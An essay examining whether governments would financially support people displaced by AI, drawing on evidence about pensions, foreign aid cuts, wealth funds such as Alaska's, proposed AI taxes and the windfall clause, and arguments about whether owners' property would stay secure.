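Most governments already spend heavily on people who neither work nor serve in the military. Public pensions cost the average OECD country 8.8% of GDP in 2023–24, according to the OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*. Italy spent 15.5%, Japan 9.1% and the United States 5.2%. Australia spent only 2.4%, because it pays less to better-off retirees and makes employers contribute to private accounts. Retired people also get far more than they need to survive. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* puts the average income of people over 65 at 87% of the whole population's, although some of that comes from savings and work.

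No rich country has dropped its pensioners, though they are the first people a government would drop if it valued people only as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The average OECD country would lose very few workers by ending pensions, and would save more than three times the share of output that the world spends on its armed forces. Whether the survival of pensions should reassure people who lose their wages to AI depends on why states pay them.

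### Why states pay pensions

*Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found that democracies spend no more of their output on pensions than non-democracies with similar incomes and populations, and possibly a little less. This makes it hard to argue that pensions exist only because older people vote in large numbers. Elections may still matter in the countries that hold them, while dictators pay pensions for other reasons, such as keeping retired officers and civil servants loyal.

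Retired people also have more time for politics. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin argue in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* that lobbying takes time, and that time is worth less to people who would earn little by working. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* (2003), they add that workers split their political effort between their age group and their occupation, while retired people put all of theirs behind their age group.

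If this is right, people whom AI put out of work could become a powerful lobby, because they would have plenty of time and one overriding demand. But they would face tougher opponents than pensioners do, because they would want a share of the profits of AI's owners, a small and rich group with one overriding interest of its own. The workers whose earnings fund pensions have many other things to lobby about.

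Pensioners have a further claim because of their past contributions. Someone who has paid a payroll tax for forty years to fund pensions sees their own pension as a debt owed to them. *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) found public pensions in at least 166 countries. A person's pension depended on past earnings in 130 of the 139 countries with data, and almost 97% of countries had a special payroll tax to fund pensions.

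Family ties and moral beliefs also help explain why states support people without wages. A pension spares working people much of the cost of keeping their own parents. Rich countries also support people with severe lifelong disabilities, who have never paid in and whom few voters expect to join, and this is hard to explain without sympathy or a sense of duty. But programmes based on need alone have usually received less money than those based on contributions. In the late 1990s, the main American welfare programme for poor old people cost under $20 billion a year, while Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health schemes for people who had paid in, cost over $500 billion. This gap is partly because the pensions left fewer old people poor enough to need welfare.

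### Whether pensions would survive the end of wages

Sceptics reply that pensions prove little about AI, since workers' taxes pay for them and workers accept them only because they expect to need them. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* gives some support to the point about expectations, noting that almost everyone will probably grow old, whereas few people expect to change their sex, race or even occupation.

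American prisoners are a small test of whether voters protect people whose situation they don't expect to share. The United States stopped paying prisoners disability benefits in 1980 and old-age pensions in 1983, even though many had paid into the scheme. Few voters expected to go to prison, but they may also have thought that prisoners deserved to lose the money, or did not need it while the state was feeding them.

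Public support for people who lose their work to AI could depend on whether voters expect to need the same help. If every job looked insecure, voters would have even more reason to support a basic income than they now have to support pensions. Support is more at risk in a long transition, when most workers still feel safe and see the unemployed as people who chose the wrong career. People who own large stakes in AI would never expect to need the payments.

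The point about taxes is harder to answer. The OECD's *Old-age pensions* explains that the vast majority of compulsory public schemes use today's contributions to pay today's pensioners. An OECD report quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore suggests that contributions pay for up to three quarters of Italy's public pensions, which is as much as 12% of GDP. If the labour share halved and contribution rates stayed the same, Italy would have to find up to 6% of GDP elsewhere. It could use taxes on spending or on any profits that it was able to tax, as it already does for the rest of its pension bill.

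Population ageing shows how governments treat pensioners when there are fewer workers to support each one. The OECD expects the number of people over 65 per 100 people aged 20 to 64 to rise by 69% between 2024 and 2054. Yet it projects that pension spending will rise only from 8.8% to 10.0% of GDP by 2050. Spending per older person would therefore fall by about a third relative to output per working-age adult. Governments are limiting spending mostly by raising retirement ages and reducing future retirees' pensions. Slovenia is tying pension increases more to prices and less to wages, and Slovakia is freezing an annual bonus until 2028.

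Support erodes slowly here rather than ending, much as in the earlier calculation, where a state keeps living standards fixed while the economy grows. Pensioners whose payments rose only with prices would keep their purchasing power through an AI boom but receive none of the new wealth.

Poor countries have less of this system to erode. Most of their workers have no formal employer to deduct contributions, and in low-income countries only a minority of old people receive a pension. But a country can build such a system without being rich. Brazil spends 8.5% of GDP on public pensions, almost as much as the OECD average.

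### Aid to people in other countries

Rich countries spend far less on people abroad than on people at home. The members of the OECD's aid committee gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The average OECD country spends about 34 times that share of its output on pensions. Poor countries received less than the full $174.3 billion, because $23 billion of it was spent on refugees inside the donor countries.

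Official development assistance (ODA) fell by 23.1% after inflation in 2025, the largest yearly drop on record, although the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also cut aid. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts a further drop of 6.9% in 2026. That would bring aid to 0.23% of donors' income, on a slightly different measure, and the forecast for 2028 is 0.21%.

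Some of the deepest aid cuts hit the poorest people. Direct aid from donor governments to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3% to $24.5 billion, or about $19 a person. Malawi relies on foreign money for around 60% of its health spending, and the OECD expects its health aid to halve between 2024 and 2026. Aid for malaria control worldwide could fall by as much as 60% over the same two years.

Donor governments cut aid by almost a quarter in 2025. The OECD attributes the cuts to donors wanting to reduce deficits, spend more on defence and favour priorities at home. AI did not cause them, and Malawians had not become less useful to rich countries. Rivalry between states is therefore already diverting money from people, and foreigners are losing it faster than citizens, whose pensions are being trimmed over decades.

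Donors also give more where their own interests are at stake. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, much of it in loans from the European Union, while the least developed countries received $28.1 billion in total. Aid last fell for three years in a row between 1992 and 1995, just after the Cold War, when rich countries had less need of allies in poor ones. This pattern fits the argument about AI as it applies to people abroad. Self-interest does not explain all aid, though. Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark each gave more than 0.7% of their national income in 2025, and eight donors increased their aid that year.

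### Why a basic income would stop at the border

A government that introduced a basic income would probably treat it more like a pension than like aid. It would raise the money from its own taxpayers and pay it to people its laws recognise as members. It would also answer to voters, who would have to share the money with any outsiders it let in. Many governments already pay pensions to retired citizens who have moved abroad, so a German pensioner in Kenya can draw a German pension while her Kenyan neighbours have no claim on it, however poor they are.

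Cost would be an obstacle at first. Paying everyone in the world the extreme-poverty line of $1,095 a year would take about $9 trillion, or roughly a third of US output in 2024. If that output doubled five times, the cost would be about 1% of it. The United States could then easily afford it, but 1% is still four times the share that donors now give.

Drago and Laine doubt that even the United States, which they consider the most liberal great power in history, would pay a basic income to non-citizens. They also think any state would be reluctant to tax its AI companies to fund a basic income for its own people, because it could fall behind states that did not tax theirs. The earlier calculations suggest that this disadvantage would be small for a rich country if the payments were modest.

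Their phrase "a global caste system" describes a world in which people could not escape the country they were born in. The economist Branko Milanovic estimated in 2015 that people's country of residence and how income is distributed there already accounted for more than half of the differences in income between people worldwide. But today some people leave, and many others live on what migrants send home. The World Bank estimated that migrants sent about $685 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, almost four times all official aid in 2025. Labour-replacing AI would remove most of that income, along with the export work discussed earlier, and leave aid as the main link between rich countries' wealth and poor countries' people.

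### Who would receive the income from AI

Most of the equipment that would produce this income is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

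Sales are even more lopsided between the two leading countries. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But revenue can be a poor measure of who benefits. A clinic in Nairobi that runs a free Chinese model benefits without paying the model's developer. Shareholders in American AI companies also live in many countries, though few live in the poorest ones.

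A government without chips or AI companies would need other things to tax or sell. Drago and Laine expect land and energy to keep their value because AI companies would need them. They also cite an estimate that Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, or roughly $220,000 per person. That figure is far too high as a guide to income because it excludes the cost of mining. Mining already provides about a third of Congo's state revenue, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

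Still, scarce minerals can give a poor state some bargaining power. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which battery makers need. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. This bargaining power lasts until buyers find a substitute or a stronger state takes the mines.

Selling electricity would bring in much less at today's prices. A very large data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If Ethiopia made three cents of profit on each, it would earn about $263 million, or $2 for each of its 130 million people. The income would matter only if demand from AI raised electricity prices many times over, and Ethiopians would then have to pay those prices too. A crowded country with few minerals and costly electricity, such as Haiti, would have hardly anything to sell.

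### Public wealth funds

Alaska shares such income directly with its residents. It began putting part of its oil revenue into a public investment fund, the Permanent Fund, in the late 1970s, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment is about a ninth of $9,000, the amount used in the earlier examples as an assumption of what one adult needs to survive in a rich country.

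Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital, but not the dividend. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Alaskans kept their dividend because they vote and care about it, but politicians decide its size each year. New arrivals qualify after a full calendar year, and permanent residents and refugees can qualify as well as citizens. People who live outside the state, including other Americans, do not qualify.

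Recent plans for AI funds have similar boundaries. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. A few months before he became South Korea's president in June 2025, Lee Jae-myung suggested that the public could own 30% of any future Korean company as successful as the chipmaker Nvidia. A 2025 American law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, but only if the child is a citizen.

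A poor country could set up its own fund, but it would need capital. Based on the share of output calculated earlier, bare upkeep for everyone in Congo would cost about $52 billion a year. A fund earning 4% would have to hold $1.3 trillion to pay for that, about 18 times Congo's yearly output. Norway's fund held more than $1.3 trillion in 2025, for a population of 5.6 million.

The Marshall Islands shows that foreign money can fill such a fund. In November 2025 this Pacific country began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped to build, partly as compensation for testing nuclear weapons there. The United States also wants military access to the islands. A similar payment in Congo would cost thousands of times as much, because Congo has over 100 million people and the Marshall Islands has only a few tens of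 thousands.

### Taxes, computing power and international sharing

Other proposals would tax AI companies directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that the government could take about 3% of the revenue an AI company earns each time someone uses its models. That October, Anthropic published a list of policies for economists to study, including national funds with stakes in AI and taxes on computing power. If AI companies had sales of $1 trillion a year, a 3% tax would raise $30 billion, which is $88 for each American or less than $4 for each person in the world.

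In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments could replace taxes on work with taxes on spending as wages shrink. They add that if AI systems later used most of the economy's resources themselves, people's spending would also become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. In their 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue for steep taxes on capital, which they think countries would have to coordinate because capital can move across borders.

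A poor country gains from these taxes only if it can tax sales to its own users or if someone else shares the proceeds, and neither is easy. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country with less to offer the United States would find such pressure harder to resist. United Nations members are negotiating a tax treaty that could give countries stronger rights to tax foreign digital services, but the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, left the talks in February 2025.

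Some people would rather share AI computing power than profits. In a July 2025 podcast interview, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman imagined dividing a large part of the world's AI output equally among all eight billion people, who could use, sell or pool their shares. This is one of the few proposals that include poor countries from the start. A farmer in Malawi would probably sell her share, so its value to her would be whatever an AI company would pay. She would also depend on the owners of distant data centres to honour it.

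In a more modest version, India's government has arranged for local researchers and companies to rent about 38,000 AI chips at less than a dollar an hour. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million advanced chips or their equivalent, so India's 38,000 are about 0.2% of it. Cheap chips can help Indian firms make products the country would otherwise import, but they do not give an income to people without work.

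The proposals for poor countries are mostly small or voluntary. In February 2026 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build basic AI skills and computing capacity. That is equal to about 7% of the amount donors cut from aid in 2025. African governments announced a $60 billion AI fund in April 2025, but they planned to raise it from private investors and donors as well as their own budgets. Both funds would help countries use AI rather than replace lost wages.

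In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a much larger scheme in *The Windfall Clause*, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reached a large share of world output. If one company's profits equaled 5% of world output and it gave away a fifth of them, everyone on Earth could receive about $140 a year. Companies might agree because the promise costs nothing unless they become richer than any company has ever been.

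Such a promise is weak because the company may change it before it falls due. Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits, so that the world would receive the rest if AGI came to dominate the economy, but later moved to remove the cap. It completed the change in October 2025, leaving its charitable foundation with about 26% of the company. Private giving could still help, and it crosses borders more easily than public money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

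| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives the money in most versions | What people in a poor country would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | The state, from resources or company shares | Residents or citizens | Minerals to sell, or a foreign donor |
| Tax on AI profits or use | AI companies and their customers | The government that collects it | The right to tax foreign companies |
| Shares in computing power | Owners of data centres | Everyone in Altman's version, local firms in India's | A foreign owner who honours the shares |
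| Windfall clause | Companies with enormous profits | Potentially anyone | A company that keeps its promise |

### Whether owners would be safe

All these plans assume that owning something will still protect people when their work does not. Fernando Borretti, who writes the blog borretti.me, disputes this in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. He imagines an economy in which AI does all the work, a small group of shareholders owns the companies, and the state enforces their property rights. Neither production nor the state depends on these shareholders, who have, he writes, "no army, no economic value". In a war for its survival, the state might want their factories and planes immediately. If they resisted, it could arrest them and change the names on the share register, and the same AI systems would carry on producing.

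Borretti considers three replies. The first is that the rich already control the state. He thinks they have much less power than people suppose, because governments keep the most powerful weapons for themselves and most of the public would not defend billionaires. The second is that countries that respect property do better than those that seize it. He answers that this is true only because people work and invest less when they fear losing the results, whereas an obedient AI would work equally hard for any owner. The third, which he takes more seriously, is that an economy where people work alongside AI might outperform one run by AI alone. But he wants a rigorous argument that this is likely, and the discussion of comparative advantage above does not provide one.

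His answer about incentives leaves out the period when people are still building the machines. Investors would stop funding expensive data centres if they expected the state to seize them. A government that wants advanced AI therefore has good reason to respect property until AI can finance and build its own successors. After that, owners may be much less safe.

Courts have sometimes approved wartime seizures of property and sometimes stopped them. Russia has confiscated companies and other assets worth about $50 billion since invading Ukraine in 2022, and its courts have approved the seizures. In 1952, during the Korean War, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no right to seize the country's steel mills, and he gave them back. He could not easily have ignored the ruling, because voters, soldiers and officials expected him to comply. Borretti's argument is strongest where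 machines have replaced the soldiers and officials.

A seizure could also benefit ordinary people. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies live well partly because their governments took over foreign oil companies' assets. A state strong enough to take AI companies from their owners could use the profits to support everyone without a wage. Borretti does not expect this to end well, because he thinks states would then hand their decisions to AI to win wars, leaving even presidents and generals with only nominal control. Until then, people's welfare would depend less on who owned the AI companies than on whether the public could still influence the government.

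Property held abroad is at greater risk because its owners cannot vote in the country that holds it. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York, and later set aside half of it for possible claims by relatives of victims of the 11 September attacks. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. Both were responses to violence, and most countries' foreign savings have been safe for decades. But a poor country that followed the advice to buy shares in American AI companies would be trusting the United States to let those companies keep paying dividends to people whose work, trade and friendship it might no longer need.
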